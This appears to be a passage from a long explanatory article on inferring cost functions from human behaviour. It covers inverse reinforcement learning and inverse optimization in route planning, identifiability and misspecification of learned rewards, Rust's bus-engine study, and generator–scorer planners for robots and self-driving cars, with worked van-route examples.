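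With the richest cost function, the other three algorithms scored within half a percentage point of one another. Changing the cost function had a much larger effect, as moving from a weighted sum to the richest version raised the score by nearly five points with each of the three. Most of this gain came from the street parameters, which numbered 360 million worldwide, while the weighted sums had 3,900 parameters.

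The study reports that its new algorithm beat the next-best learned method by 0.4 per cent for cars and 0.2 per cent for two-wheelers, margins that few travellers would notice. The researchers call both differences statistically significant, but the p-values were 0.051 and 0.122, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They consider their test conservative because it ignores that both methods were tested on the same trips.

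The importance of the street parameters suggests that the recorded features left out much of what guides drivers. Cost functions trained in one region also did worse in others, which the researchers attribute to local preferences.

### A gate in Nottingham

One street parameter corrected a mistake in the map. A road in Nottingham has a gate that is almost never closed, and drivers regularly used the road, but Google's data marked it as private property because of the gate. The hand-tuned formula therefore gave the road a high cost and sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the penalty, and began to recommend it. In Spokane, the model learned a large penalty for a road that the map wrongly showed as open to cars.

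These parameters are part of the cost function, but they don't describe anybody's preferences. Nottingham's drivers don't especially like that road. The planner's model of the world was wrong, and the training program could only correct the error by changing a cost. For suggesting routes, this works just as well. But if somebody locked the gate for good, the planner would keep sending drivers there until new data changed the parameter, even if an engineer had updated the map. In Syracuse, the model made the same kind of correction for a road that is occasionally closed, but a fixed reward stays the same whether or not the road is open that day.

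Looking for the largest street parameters is therefore a useful check. The researchers found these examples this way, and they knew from each parameter which part of the map to inspect.

### Learning the order of a day's deliveries

Google's planner finds a route between two places, but a delivery driver also has to choose the order in which to visit many stops. In 2021 Amazon ran a contest, with scientific support from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to predict the orders that experienced drivers choose. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which consist of 9,184 routes that Amazon's drivers completed in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas. The contestants received 6,112 routes for training, each labelled as low, medium or high quality. Amazon tested their programs on the other 3,072, all of high quality.

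The average training route had 148 stops, which a driver could visit in about 10²⁵⁸ different orders. The backward pass is little help here, because the cost of finishing depends on which stops remain. The program would need a separate Z for every combination of current stop and remaining stops, which is about 96 million combinations for only 23 stops. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason the contest entries that used inverse reinforcement learning did poorly.

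Their own method, which a journal published in 2025, belongs to inverse optimization. This is operations researchers' name for inferring the costs in an optimization problem from its solutions. The loss is very close to the one in margin planning:

loss = cost of the driver's route − lowest value, over all routes, of (cost − number of links that differ from the driver's)

A link is a direct journey from one stop to the next. Since a route either uses a link or doesn't, the program can account for the number of differences between a route and the driver's by adjusting the link costs. It adds 1 to the cost of every link the driver used and subtracts 1 from the cost of every other link. The result is still an ordinary routing problem, so existing software can solve it. After each example, the program lowers the cost of links that only the driver used and raises the cost of links that only the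 software's route used.

Amazon had blurred the exact location of each stop to protect customers' privacy, but the data included its planning zone. Drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next, so Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues learned a cost for travelling from each zone to every other, starting from the straight-line distance. Other software then arranged the stops within the zones.

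The contest's score measures how far a predicted order is from the driver's, and identical orders score zero. A general version of inverse optimization scored 0.0535, which would have come 11th among the 48 finalists (Merchán and colleagues count 45 final submissions). The researchers' final version scored 0.0302, which would have come second. These ranks are not strictly comparable, because the researchers did this work after the contest, while the contestants had to submit programs without seeing the test routes.

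Some of the improvement between the two versions came from patterns the researchers found in the zone codes. Zone T-7.1C, for example, belongs to region T-7, and drivers tend to finish a region before leaving it. The final version adds a fixed penalty of 1 for changing region, another for changing area within a region, and a third for moving between zones with very different codes. The starting costs were much smaller than 1, so these penalties largely determine the order, and the learned costs mainly affect the choice between orders with equal penalties. The researchers also improved the training algorithm, and their comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

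The method needs relatively little data. With a fifth of the training routes, it scored 0.0334, still enough for second place, and learning the costs for the largest depot took about 16 minutes. It put about 32 per cent of the zones in the wrong position, but it usually swapped them with nearby zones, which hardly affects the score.

Instead of learning a cost function, the winning entry used similar past routes to infer which zones belong together and which come first. It then searched for a short route that obeyed these rules. This method has to keep all the past routes, whereas a learned cost function replaces them with a fixed list of numbers. But the result suggests that some of what experienced drivers know is easier to express as rules than as costs.

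### Finding weights from a smooth movement

A driver's speed or the path of a robot's arm can vary by any amount, however small. This makes listing alternatives even less practical, but it allows a different approach based on the slope of the cost. If a plan has the lowest possible cost, no small change can improve it, so the slope there must be zero.

Suppose the van's driver can choose her speed v on a country road, in kilometres per hour. Each kilometre costs its minutes plus a weighted measure of noise:

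cost = 60/v + w × (v/100)²

The slope of this cost is −60/v² + 2wv/10,000. If she drives at 50, setting the slope to zero gives −0.024 + 0.01w = 0, so w = 2.4. The program finds the weight without running a planner or evaluating the cost at any other speed.

If 50 is also the speed limit, she may be driving at 50 only because the law stops her from going faster. The condition becomes

−0.024 + 0.01w + λ = 0

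where λ, which cannot be negative, measures how strongly the limit holds her back. The program can now conclude only that w is at most 2.4. Mathematicians call these rules the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. A program that ignores the limit will overestimate how much she dislikes noise.

*Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger, 2019) applies the conditions to whole movements, with one equation for each control at each moment. The positions and controls are known from the recording, so only the weights and the λs are unknown. If the cost is a weighted sum, the equations are linear in these unknowns. Real recordings contain errors, so no weights will satisfy every equation exactly, and the program finds the weights that bring the slopes closest to zero.

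The method can work from a short excerpt, because any part of a lowest-cost path is also the lowest-cost path between its ends. In a simulation of a pendulum, half a second of movement was enough to recover the true cost function, while two methods that did not fix the end point failed even with much longer recordings. The program can also find limits that were not specified in advance, by treating the extremes in the recording as possible limits and keeping those with a large λ. When the pendulum's motor had run at full power, the program correctly identified the maximum. In recordings of three people moving an object together with a robot, a model with limits on shoulder movement predicted each person's movements with low error.

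A slope of zero shows only that small changes would not help. A driver may pass a parked lorry smoothly on the right when passing on the left would have been even better. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, accept this limitation and require only that each demonstration be better than its close variations. Such a demonstration can still show how much comfort the driver gives up for an extra half metre of clearance. But a planner that uses the learned weights may find a completely different path with a lower cost, and the equations don't show when this will happen.

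One way to test new weights is to run the planner with them during training. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, do this with a version of the maximum entropy method. The program calculates a change to the weights, runs the planner and compares the new path with the demonstration. If the path isn't closer in either its features or its cost, the program tries a smaller change. It then uses the planner's path as an alternative for the next step. In three simulated tasks, where an object had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, the program kept only the latest alternative and finished after six, two and two steps. Two earlier methods began with 20 random variations of the demonstration. One failed to learn to avoid obstacles. In one task, the other weighted avoidance so heavily that the object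 never reached the target from some starting points.

Mehrdad and colleagues generated their demonstrations with the same kind of planner, using weights they chose themselves. A cost function that explained each demonstration perfectly therefore existed, which is rarely true for recordings of people.

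## What the data leave undetermined

A driver who always takes route C shows that it costs her less than A and less than B. Comparing C with A gives

11 + 0.5w < 10 + 2w, so 1 < 1.5w and w > 2/3

and comparing C with B gives

11 + 0.5w < 14, so 0.5w < 3 and w < 6

Every w between these limits fits her behaviour perfectly, so narrowing the range requires trips that offer her different roads. If one road is slower but passes fewer houses, the two roads tie when w equals the extra minutes divided by the residential kilometres avoided. Her choice shows whether her w is above or below that value. If the dispatcher could always find two roads that tie in the middle of the remaining range, each trip would halve the range, and five trips would reduce its width from 5.33 to 0.17.

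This works because the van's cost function has only one unknown weight. If every street has its own parameter, as in Google Maps, some uncertainty remains no matter how many trips the program learns from.

### Tolls and refunds

Suppose route C runs through a square. At w = 1, it costs 6 to reach the square and 5.5 to go on to the customer. If we add an imaginary toll of 4 to every street into the square and subtract 4 from every street out, the two parts cost 10 and 1.5, but the total is still 11.5. The toll also cancels on any other route through the square. On trips that end at the square, it raises the cost of every route by 4, so the ranking doesn't change there either. We therefore can't tell from records of trips whether the toll belongs in the driver's cost function.

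Each junction can have its own toll, h:

new cost of a street = old cost + h(junction it leads to) − h(junction it leaves)

Machine-learning researchers call this potential shaping. If later costs count for less, a discount factor multiplies the first h. If an action has several possible results, the formula uses the average of h over those results.

The toll does harm when the map changes. Suppose the city opens a second road to the square, and the programmer gives it a cost of 7, based on its minutes and houses. For the driver, the new route costs 7 + 5.5 = 12.5, so she stays on C. For a planner whose learned costs include the toll, the new route costs only 7 + 1.5 = 8.5, because it includes the refund but not the toll, so the planner sends the van down the new road.

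Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the usual models of behaviour, this kind of ambiguity is harmless as long as the planner works in the environment where it learned. They could not guarantee good behaviour in a new environment. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its rewards in a city and then fails in the countryside, where traffic behaves differently.

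Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated the size of the ambiguity for people who look ahead and choose according to the usual formula. On a map of 100 junctions with three turnings each, there are 300 rewards to find, one for each turning. The probabilities at each junction must add up to 1, so even perfect records of people's choices supply only 200 independent numbers. This leaves 100 numbers undetermined, equivalent to an arbitrary toll at each junction. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data from the same environment does not reduce this ambiguity, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to situations and actions that vary continuously.

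Rawat and Rust describe an extreme case in which a program could set the reward for each turning to the logarithm of the probability that the driver takes it. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly, and a planner that uses it will reproduce her choices. But it only records what she did, so it becomes useless when the roads change.

### Watching people under different conditions

To remove the tolls, a program has to separate the immediate cost of a turning from the cost of the rest of the journey. Cao and colleagues proved that observing people under two sets of conditions can be enough, provided that the reward is the same in both and either the discount factor or the results of the actions differ sufficiently. In the example with 100 junctions, the program then has 300 equations for 200 unknown values, one for each junction under each set of conditions.

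For example, if the driver ignores the new road to the square, 7 + 5.5 − toll must be more than 11.5, so the toll must be less than 1.

A deadline can also provide the variation. As the end of a shift approaches, a person has less future to plan for, so changes in their choices show how much of their earlier behaviour was preparation. Cao and colleagues showed that this can be enough if the reward stays the same throughout, the program is given the value of the final situation, and the available actions have sufficiently varied results.

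All these methods still leave undetermined one constant that is added to the reward at every step. In a task that never ends, such as maintaining a fleet, the constant doesn't change which plan is best. A delivery trip does end, so adding a minute to every street would favour routes with fewer streets, and the designer has to set the constant some other way.

The results also assume perfect knowledge of how often people take each action. If the two sets of conditions are almost the same, small errors in those frequencies become large errors in the inferred reward. If the two sets of records come from different people, those people may have different preferences.

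### What economists fix in advance

Economists often have records from only one set of conditions, so they fix some of the unknowns by assumption. They call this normalisation. A common version picks one action in every situation, called the anchor, and treats its reward as known. Rawat and Rust explain how the other rewards follow:

1. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions gives the difference in their total value, meaning the immediate reward plus the value of what comes after.
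2. The anchor's known reward makes it possible to calculate its total value.
3. Adding the differences gives the total value of every other action.
4. Subtracting the value of what comes after leaves each action's immediate reward.

With 100 situations, fixing the reward of one action in each supplies the 100 missing numbers. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 study of serialized fiction in which Lee and colleagues assumed that quitting a story gives a reader a reward of zero. This is plausible, but readers may dislike abandoning a story halfway. If so, the model will count some of that dislike as enjoyment of the next chapter and still fit the reading records just as well.

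The van's formula instead assumes that each street's cost depends only on minutes and residential kilometres, so it cannot include a toll. This is convenient, but it is correct only if those two features are all that matter to the driver.

A wrong assumption doesn't make every prediction wrong. According to Rawat and Rust, a 2021 paper by Kalouptsidi and colleagues shows that some predictions about new conditions are the same whichever of the possible reward functions is true. Rawat and Rust also cite two studies in which models fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted the treatment group's behavior.

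### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, shows how much a real study has to assume. Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to keep a bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. He replaced engines after about 200,000 miles on average, but individual replacements ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles, so he was not following a simple mileage rule. Rust studied 8,156 monthly records from 104 buses.

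In the model, the cost for a month is

c(x) if Zurcher keeps the engine, or R + c(0) if he replaces it

where x is the mileage since the last replacement, R is the cost of replacement and c is the running cost. Each option also has a random cost that Zurcher could see and Rust could not. For example, the workshop might be full. Zurcher picks the option with the lower total cost, including the expected cost of later months.

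Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier than in the 1975 buses, although each replacement cost $9,499 instead of $7,513. Rust explains this with a model in which Zurcher expected the newer buses' running costs to rise faster. Rust puts the increase at $3.75 a month for every 5,000 miles (multiplying the published estimates gives about $3.91), compared with $1.70 for the older buses.

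To get these figures, Rust made several assumptions:

- A new engine has a running cost of zero. Only increases affect Zurcher's decisions, so the records contain no information about the starting level.
- The random costs have a fixed spread. This sets the scale of the estimates, and the known price of a replacement then converts them into dollars.
- Zurcher's expectations about future mileage match the company's records.
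- The random costs are independent from month to month, once mileage is taken into account. A test gave strong evidence against this for the newer buses, but not for the older ones.
- Next month's costs matter 99.99 per cent as much as this month's.

The estimated running costs depend heavily on how much weight Zurcher is assumed to have given the future. If he ignored it, the estimates for the newer buses would imply that monthly running costs rise by about $126 for every 5,000 miles on the engine. A bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would then cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine, whereas Rust's preferred version gives $225. Rust rejected the larger figure as implausible, but that judgement came from knowledge of buses rather than the records. When the model allowed running costs to follow any pattern, the assumption that Zurcher ignored the future fitted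 the records as well as Rust's preferred assumption did.

If running costs rise in a straight line, the records favour the view that Zurcher planned ahead, but the evidence from the older buses is weak (p = 0.053). In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2021) reprocessed the raw data and got 0.078, mainly because 10 of the 4,292 monthly records fell into a different mileage band. The paper's abstract in the data archive describes the p-values from six such tests as essentially unchanged.

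Rust also asked Zurcher which curves best described his decisions. Zurcher chose those from Rust's two preferred formulas for running costs, in which the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8 per cent after 350,000 miles. His choice was useful evidence because the statistical tests had not rejected any of the formulas Rust tried.

### Dislike, false belief and habit

The $3.75 combines repair bills, the chance of a breakdown and how much Zurcher thought a breakdown would annoy passengers, so it is not purely a preference. Rust had no data on any of these separately. If Zurcher overestimated the chance of a breakdown, the error would carry over to any planner that used the figure.

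The van's driver could mislead a program in the same way. Suppose her w is 1, and she believes there is a one-in-ten chance that a level crossing on route C will be closed, adding 10 minutes. In her mind, C costs 11.5 + 1 = 12.5 on average, so she takes A, which costs 12. If the crossing never closes and the program assumes she knows this, it infers that her w is below 2/3. More generally, if she thinks the chance of a closure is q, preferring A to C shows only that

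w < 2/3 + 6.7q

The program can't find w without knowing q. The person might also choose A out of habit, in which case the choice is little evidence about either w or q.

| Why she avoids route C | How to check | What the planner should do |
|---|---|---|
| She dislikes something about it | Give her accurate information and see if she still avoids it | Include the dislike in the cost function |
| She wrongly believes the crossing often closes | Show her the crossing's records and see if she switches | Use the real closing times |
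| Habit | Close her usual route for a week and see if she goes back to it | Probably ignore it |

Economists usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that many machine-learning methods make the same assumption without stating it, because they learn directly from recorded results and treat these as what the person expected.

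Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is obvious. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants only to win the game. They could then use a player's choices of where to serve to infer what the player believes about the chance of winning with each kind of serve. They argue that players choose badly because these beliefs are distorted.

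Another approach is to model the beliefs explicitly, as Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) did for human movement in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*. A person reaching for an object has only a rough sense of where their hand is, so the program estimates both what the person believes at each moment and the costs that guide the movement. This is possible because researchers already have good models of how imprecise human senses and muscles are. No such model exists for what a delivery driver believes about a level crossing, but the dispatcher can ask her.

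### When the model of human error is wrong

Skalse and Abate also examined how wrong a model of human behaviour can be before it leads to a misleading reward function. The standard models tolerated some kinds of error, but even a small mistake about the discount factor or the effects of actions could make the inferred reward very inaccurate.

Arithmetic suggests why. A program finds the immediate reward by subtraction:

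immediate reward = total value − discount factor × value of what comes after

If the next state is worth 1,000 and the program uses a discount factor of 0.98 instead of the correct 0.99, its estimate of the immediate reward will be off by 10, which could easily be more than the reward itself.

Mistakes of this kind are likely. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but Skalse and Abate cite extensive research suggesting that they don't. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) works out what behaviour can reveal about such people and again finds that a form of potential shaping remains undetermined. These theorems describe the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller.

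Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied the same problem in 2023. Skalse and Abate object that they measured errors by the numerical distance between two reward functions. In the van example, a cost function with weights of 0.01 on minutes and 0 on residential kilometres is numerically very close to one with weights of 0 and 0.01, but the van always takes route A under the first and route B under the second. Weights of 1 and 1 are numerically far from weights of 100 and 100, yet the van always takes the same route under both. Skalse and Abate also object that the earlier work assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

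Experiments give more reason to think that partial improvements to the model of behaviour help. According to Skalse and Abate, a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues tested many models of behaviour from psychology. Using the wrong one could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 paper in which Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a program can't reliably learn both the reward and the model of human error from the same data, even if it favours simple explanations. A driver who always picks the lowest-cost route behaves exactly like one who has the opposite preferences and always picks the worst route by those preferences. Nobody would believe the second explanation, but the program can't reject it without outside information.

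If the program knows about a systematic error, the error can make preferences easier to infer. Suppose the driver always thinks route B takes 12 minutes instead of 14. If she still takes C, then 11 + 0.5w must be less than 12, so her w is below 2. Her trip puts w between 2/3 and 2, whereas the same trip by a driver who knew the right time would put it between 2/3 and 6. Other errors make the trip less informative. If she thought B took 16 minutes, the upper limit would rise to 10. If the program doesn't know about the error, it can infer the wrong preferences. A driver with a w of 4 who thinks B takes 12 minutes will choose B, and the program will conclude that her w is above 6.

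### Choosing a plan without knowing the weight

Uncertainty about w matters only if it changes the route, which a program can check by planning with many of the possible weights.

It does if roadworks close C, because A is better if w is below 2 and B is better if it is above 2. The planner could choose in several ways:

| Rule | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any weight that fits, such as w = 1 | A | It costs 12, against 14 for B |
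| Limit the worst possible mistake | B | B is never more than 2.7 worse than A, but A can be 8 worse than B |
| Treat all values of w as equally likely and use the average, 3.33 | B | It costs 14, against 16.7 for A |
| Treat all values of 1/w as equally likely and use the average, 0.83 | A | This is the same as w = 1.2, so A costs 12.4 and B costs 14 |

The last two rules both take an average, but they disagree because one starts from how many minutes the driver would spend to avoid a residential kilometre, and the other from how many residential kilometres she would accept to save a minute. Neither starting point is more natural, so assuming that all values are equally likely is less neutral than it sounds.

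Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, found that a standard method makes some behaviours more likely than others before the program has any data, because it treats every reward function within certain limits as equally likely. They instead set the limits so that every behaviour starts out equally likely. The planner then uses the centroid, the average of all the reward functions within those limits that fit the demonstrations. They derived a formula for this average, so the program does not have to search through the possibilities.

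Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging because picking an arbitrary reward that fits often fails in new environments, while guarding against the worst case can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. But treating all behaviour as equally likely is an assumption about people, and sometimes a poor one. In the earlier example, 59 of the hundred drivers took route C and only 5 took B.

It is usually better to collect the missing information. When the roadworks start, the dispatcher can ask the driver whether she would rather take A or B. Her answer will show whether w is above or below 2, which is all the planner needs. If there is no time to ask, the choice of rule should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Averaging is reasonable for a van that might lose a few minutes, but if a plan is dangerous under some of the possible cost functions, it is safer to limit the worst case.

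## Generating new plans as well as ranking given ones

Suppose the van's map is missing a road through an industrial estate. That road would allow a fourth route, D, which takes 10.5 minutes and passes no houses. At w = 1, D costs 10.5, against 11.5 for C, 12 for A and 14 for B, and it is the best route for any w above 0.25. But the planner can't choose a route that isn't on its list, whatever the weight, so the van keeps taking C however much data the dispatcher collects about the driver.

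Dijkstra's algorithm would find D if the map were complete, but nobody has a complete map of the ways a robot arm can reach a shelf, or of the possible plans for opening a second depot. For such problems, engineers often split the planner into a generator, which produces candidate plans, and a scorer, which picks one. The scorer can be a learned cost function.

### The chance that a good plan is on the list

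If each draw from the generator has a probability p of being a good plan, and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of K draws is good is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.05 and K = 64, all 64 draws fail about 4 per cent of the time, so coverage is 0.96.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that real coverage is lower than this if p varies from problem to problem. For example, a generator might find a good route 10 per cent of the time on half of the van's trips and never on the other half. The average p is still 0.05, but coverage with 64 draws is only about 0.5, and more draws can't raise it above 0.5.

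The chance p that a random plan is right is much lower for longer plans. If a plan has ten steps and a random guess is right half the time at each, p is about 0.001, and 64 draws have a 6 per cent chance of including a correct plan. Cheng, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAGE*, compared random and learned candidates on simulated robots with goals up to 150 time steps away. At the longest distance, a planner that began with 300 random candidates pushed a block into place in 4.7 per cent of trials. With the same number of candidates from a learned generator, it succeeded in 64.7 per cent. Part of the gain came from giving the planner intermediate goals.

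Good coverage is useful only if the planner can tell which candidate is good. Without a scorer, a program can take a vote, returning the most common answer. Bay and Yearick point out that when the most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the vote more certain to return it. *ScaleDiag* (2026) found this problem in models that locate items on a computer screen. In 23.1 per cent of cases, the samples included both correct and incorrect locations. Picking the most central location changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points, because the correct one often appeared only once or twice in eight samples. A learned cost function can do better than a vote because it can pick a plan that the generator proposed only once.

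### Two sources of loss

A planner's result can fall short because the candidates were poor or because the scorer chose badly among them:

loss = (cost of the best candidate − cost of the best possible plan) + (cost of the chosen candidate − cost of the best candidate)

All these costs use the person's true weights. If the driver's true w is 1, the van's losses are:

| Candidates | w used by the scorer | Route chosen | Loss from the candidates | Loss from the choice |
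|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | C | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0 | A | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | A | 0 | 1.5 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | D | 0 | 0 |

When the scorer ignores houses, adding D to the list achieves nothing. The van still takes A, and the total loss is still 1.5.

A scorer can be wrong about every plan and still choose well. For example, if it underestimates every route's travel time by five minutes, the ranking stays the same. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *CriticJEPA* that the chosen plan can be worse than the best candidate by at most the difference between the scorer's largest and smallest signed errors on the candidates.

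### How generators produce plans

A generator has to handle situations with several good plans. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can grip a square object in either of two orientations, 90 degrees apart. A network trained to minimize its average error predicted a diagonal grip halfway between the two, which always missed. A second network, which predicted only the more likely orientation, gave an invalid grip just 3 per cent of the time but never produced the other one. The paper's generator gave an invalid grip 14 per cent of the time, but 16 draws from it always included both good orientations. The generator is the most useful of the three when a scorer can discard its invalid grips.

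There are four common kinds of learned generator, and all of them learn from recorded plans.

An autoregressive generator produces a plan one step at a time, drawing each action from probabilities that depend on the actions before it. An early mistake can therefore affect the rest of the plan.

A variational generator trains two networks. One compresses each recorded plan into a few numbers, and the other reconstructs the plan from those numbers and the current situation. Training also keeps the distribution of the numbers close to a standard bell curve. To make a new plan, the program draws numbers from the bell curve and runs the second network once, which is very fast.

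A diffusion generator uses a network trained to predict the random noise added to recorded plans. To make a new plan, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, forming all the steps of the plan together. This requires running the network many times.

Flow matching also turns noise into a plan, but the network learns which direction to move in:

point on the path = (1 − t) × noise + t × recorded plan

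direction = recorded plan − noise

Here t runs from 0 to 1. If the plan is a single speed of 50 km/h and the noise is 20, the direction is 50 − 20 = 30. A program that takes four equal steps from 20 adds 7.5 each time and arrives at 50. With many recorded plans, different starting noise leads to different plans.

Tree search needs no recorded plans, but it does need a model of what each action leads to and a cost function to guide it. The usual version, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps:

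1. Follow the tree of actions tried so far, favouring branches that have turned out well or that the program has rarely tried.
2. Add a new action at the end of the branch.
3. Estimate the cost of continuing from there, for instance by simulating the rest of the plan with a simple rule.
4. Update the averages for every action on the branch.

Language models can generate plans as text, one token at a time. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to plan for instructions such as "craft a furnace" in a simulated world. The model first extracted a standard list of subtasks from all the instructions. For each instruction, it wrote a short plan, predicted which subtasks had to come first, and expanded the plan into several detailed versions based on different predictions.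 A separate agent then learned to carry out these plans.

### Comparing the generators

*Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control* (Li, Jafari and Matta, October 2026) compared these four kinds and a simpler network that represents plans as a mixture of bell curves. The task was to push a ball up a slope, around an obstacle and into a goal. In one experiment, every planner used the same accurate simulator and scoring rules, so differences in success came from the candidate plans. Each generator had 18 trials at each number of candidates.

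With only eight candidates, the learned generators succeeded in most trials. The standard alternative, which draws random plans and then searches around the best ones, always failed. With 128 candidates, the learned generators' results were:

| Generator | Successes in 18 trials | Candidates that were feasible | Time to generate | Total planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 18 | 100% | 50 ms | 411 ms |
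| Variational | 17 | 92.1% | 0.4 ms | 352 ms |
| Flow matching | 14 | 83.9% | 3.9 ms | 354 ms |
| Autoregressive | 14 | 82.1% | 14 ms | 360 ms |
| Mixture of bell curves | 11 | 82.4% | 0.8 ms | 346 ms |

The variational generator produced candidates over 100 times faster than diffusion, but total planning time differed by only about 15 per cent because simulating and scoring the candidates took most of that time. With a target of about 50 milliseconds per decision, the variational generator succeeded in 16 of 18 trials, and in all 18 trials with new starting points and goals. The random search failed every time. A much larger random search closed most of the gap, so a learned generator mainly saves computation.

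A separate experiment, with different training data, used no scorer. Each generator proposed one plan at a time, and the robot carried out the plan's first action before receiving a new plan. In 90 trials, diffusion succeeded 81 times, the variational generator 49, flow matching 43 and the autoregressive generator twice. When the researchers gave diffusion the wrong value for the board's sideways tilt, its success rate fell by 80 percentage points. The experiment covered one task and a few trained models of different sizes, so it doesn't establish a general ranking.

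### Which candidates a scorer can tell apart

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether a scorer's accuracy depends on where the candidate plans come from. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. The scorer used a world model, a network that predicts the result of a series of actions, and gave each plan a cost based on how far its predicted result was from the goal.

The researchers saved the simulator's exact state at 300 moments. From each saved state, they carried out 24 plans, eight from each of three sources. The first source was a search that repeatedly adjusts a plan to lower its predicted cost. The second was recorded movements from similar situations, and the third was a flow-matching generator given the goal.

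| Source of the eight plans | Correlation of predicted and actual ranking | Scorer picked the best plan | Actual error of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 |
| Recorded movements | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 |
| Flow-matching generator | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 |

Random choice would pick the best plan 12.5 per cent of the time, and the scorer did no better on plans from the search, which had exploited errors in its predictions. The scorer was most accurate on recorded movements, but the plans it chose from them were worse than those it chose from the other two sources, because the robot had made those movements on the way to other goals. Choosing a source by ranking accuracy alone would therefore have led to the worst plans.

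On complete maze tasks, the original search succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time across three world models. Following a single plan from the generator at each decision succeeded 44.7 per cent of the time, and letting the scorer choose among 100 to 200 plans raised this to 78.7 per cent. Using fewer plans but adjusting each one slightly before scoring raised it further, to 89.1 per cent, and took about a twenty-sixth of the original search's computation. In a task with a cube, a single generated plan always succeeded, so the scorer could not raise the success rate.

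These costs measured distance to a goal and were not learned from people. The experiment is still relevant to learned cost functions, which can also be accurate on familiar plans and unreliable on unusual ones.

### Alternatives to a single human path

A recording of a human driver shows one path through each scene. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* compared that path with alternatives during training but treated the human's path as the best. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave the alternatives their own scores. Its system, DriveSTA, appeared in November 2026.

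For each scene, the program made thousands of versions of the human's path by bending it smoothly to the side and stretching or shortening it. It simulated a car following each version among the recorded traffic and scored the result from 0 to 100, based on collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to a possible collision and comfort. Small changes often ruined a good path. About 49 per cent of the retained paths scored 100, but 34 per cent scored zero.

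After further checks, the researchers kept about 2.6 million good alternative paths from 95,998 scenes, or about 27 per scene. They trained the generator to produce both these paths and the human's, and trained the scorer on good and bad paths. The generator proposed 64 paths in each test scene.

| Training | Average score of the best of 64 paths | Average score of the chosen path | Loss from the choice |
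|---|---|---|---|
| Human path, with scores for the generator's own proposals | 99.31 | 93.92 | 5.39 |
| The same, plus the scored alternatives | 99.75 | 94.76 | 4.99 |

Even before the change, the 64 paths nearly always included an excellent one. After the change, the chosen paths fell 5.24 points short of a perfect score, and 4.99 of those points came from choosing the wrong path. Improving this generator further could add at most 0.25 points unless the scorer also improved.

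The full system adds a second stage, which adjusts all 64 paths and scores them again. Training that stage on the screened alternatives instead of only the human's path raised the average score of the best path by 2.83 points, but raised that of the chosen path by only 1.51. The researchers also swapped the scorers from the two stages. Each scorer chose better among the kind of paths it had been trained on, so a firm that replaces its generator would probably need to retrain its scorer.

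The full system scored 95.14, against 94.85 for the earlier planner it was based on, and took about a quarter of the time. The researchers trained each version once and reported its best result on the test scenes, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence.

In 55 per cent of the scenes with good alternatives, at least one alternative outscored the human driver. This doesn't show that people would prefer it. The humans lost points almost entirely for slow progress, and they may have had reasons for going slowly that the score doesn't include. The recorded traffic also can't react to the new path. Every alternative is a bent version of the human's path, so the method may miss a completely different manoeuvre, the equivalent of route D.

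### A tree search with a cost learned from drivers

Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) built *TreeIRL* at Motional, a self-driving car company, to control a car's speed along its lane. It generates plans with a tree search that learns nothing from drivers, then scores them with a function learned from drivers. The car can change its acceleration in one of five ways every half second, so an eight-second plan has 5¹⁶ versions, about 153 billion. The search runs for 400 rounds, which takes about 10 milliseconds, and passes 100 plans from its most-visited branches to the scorer.

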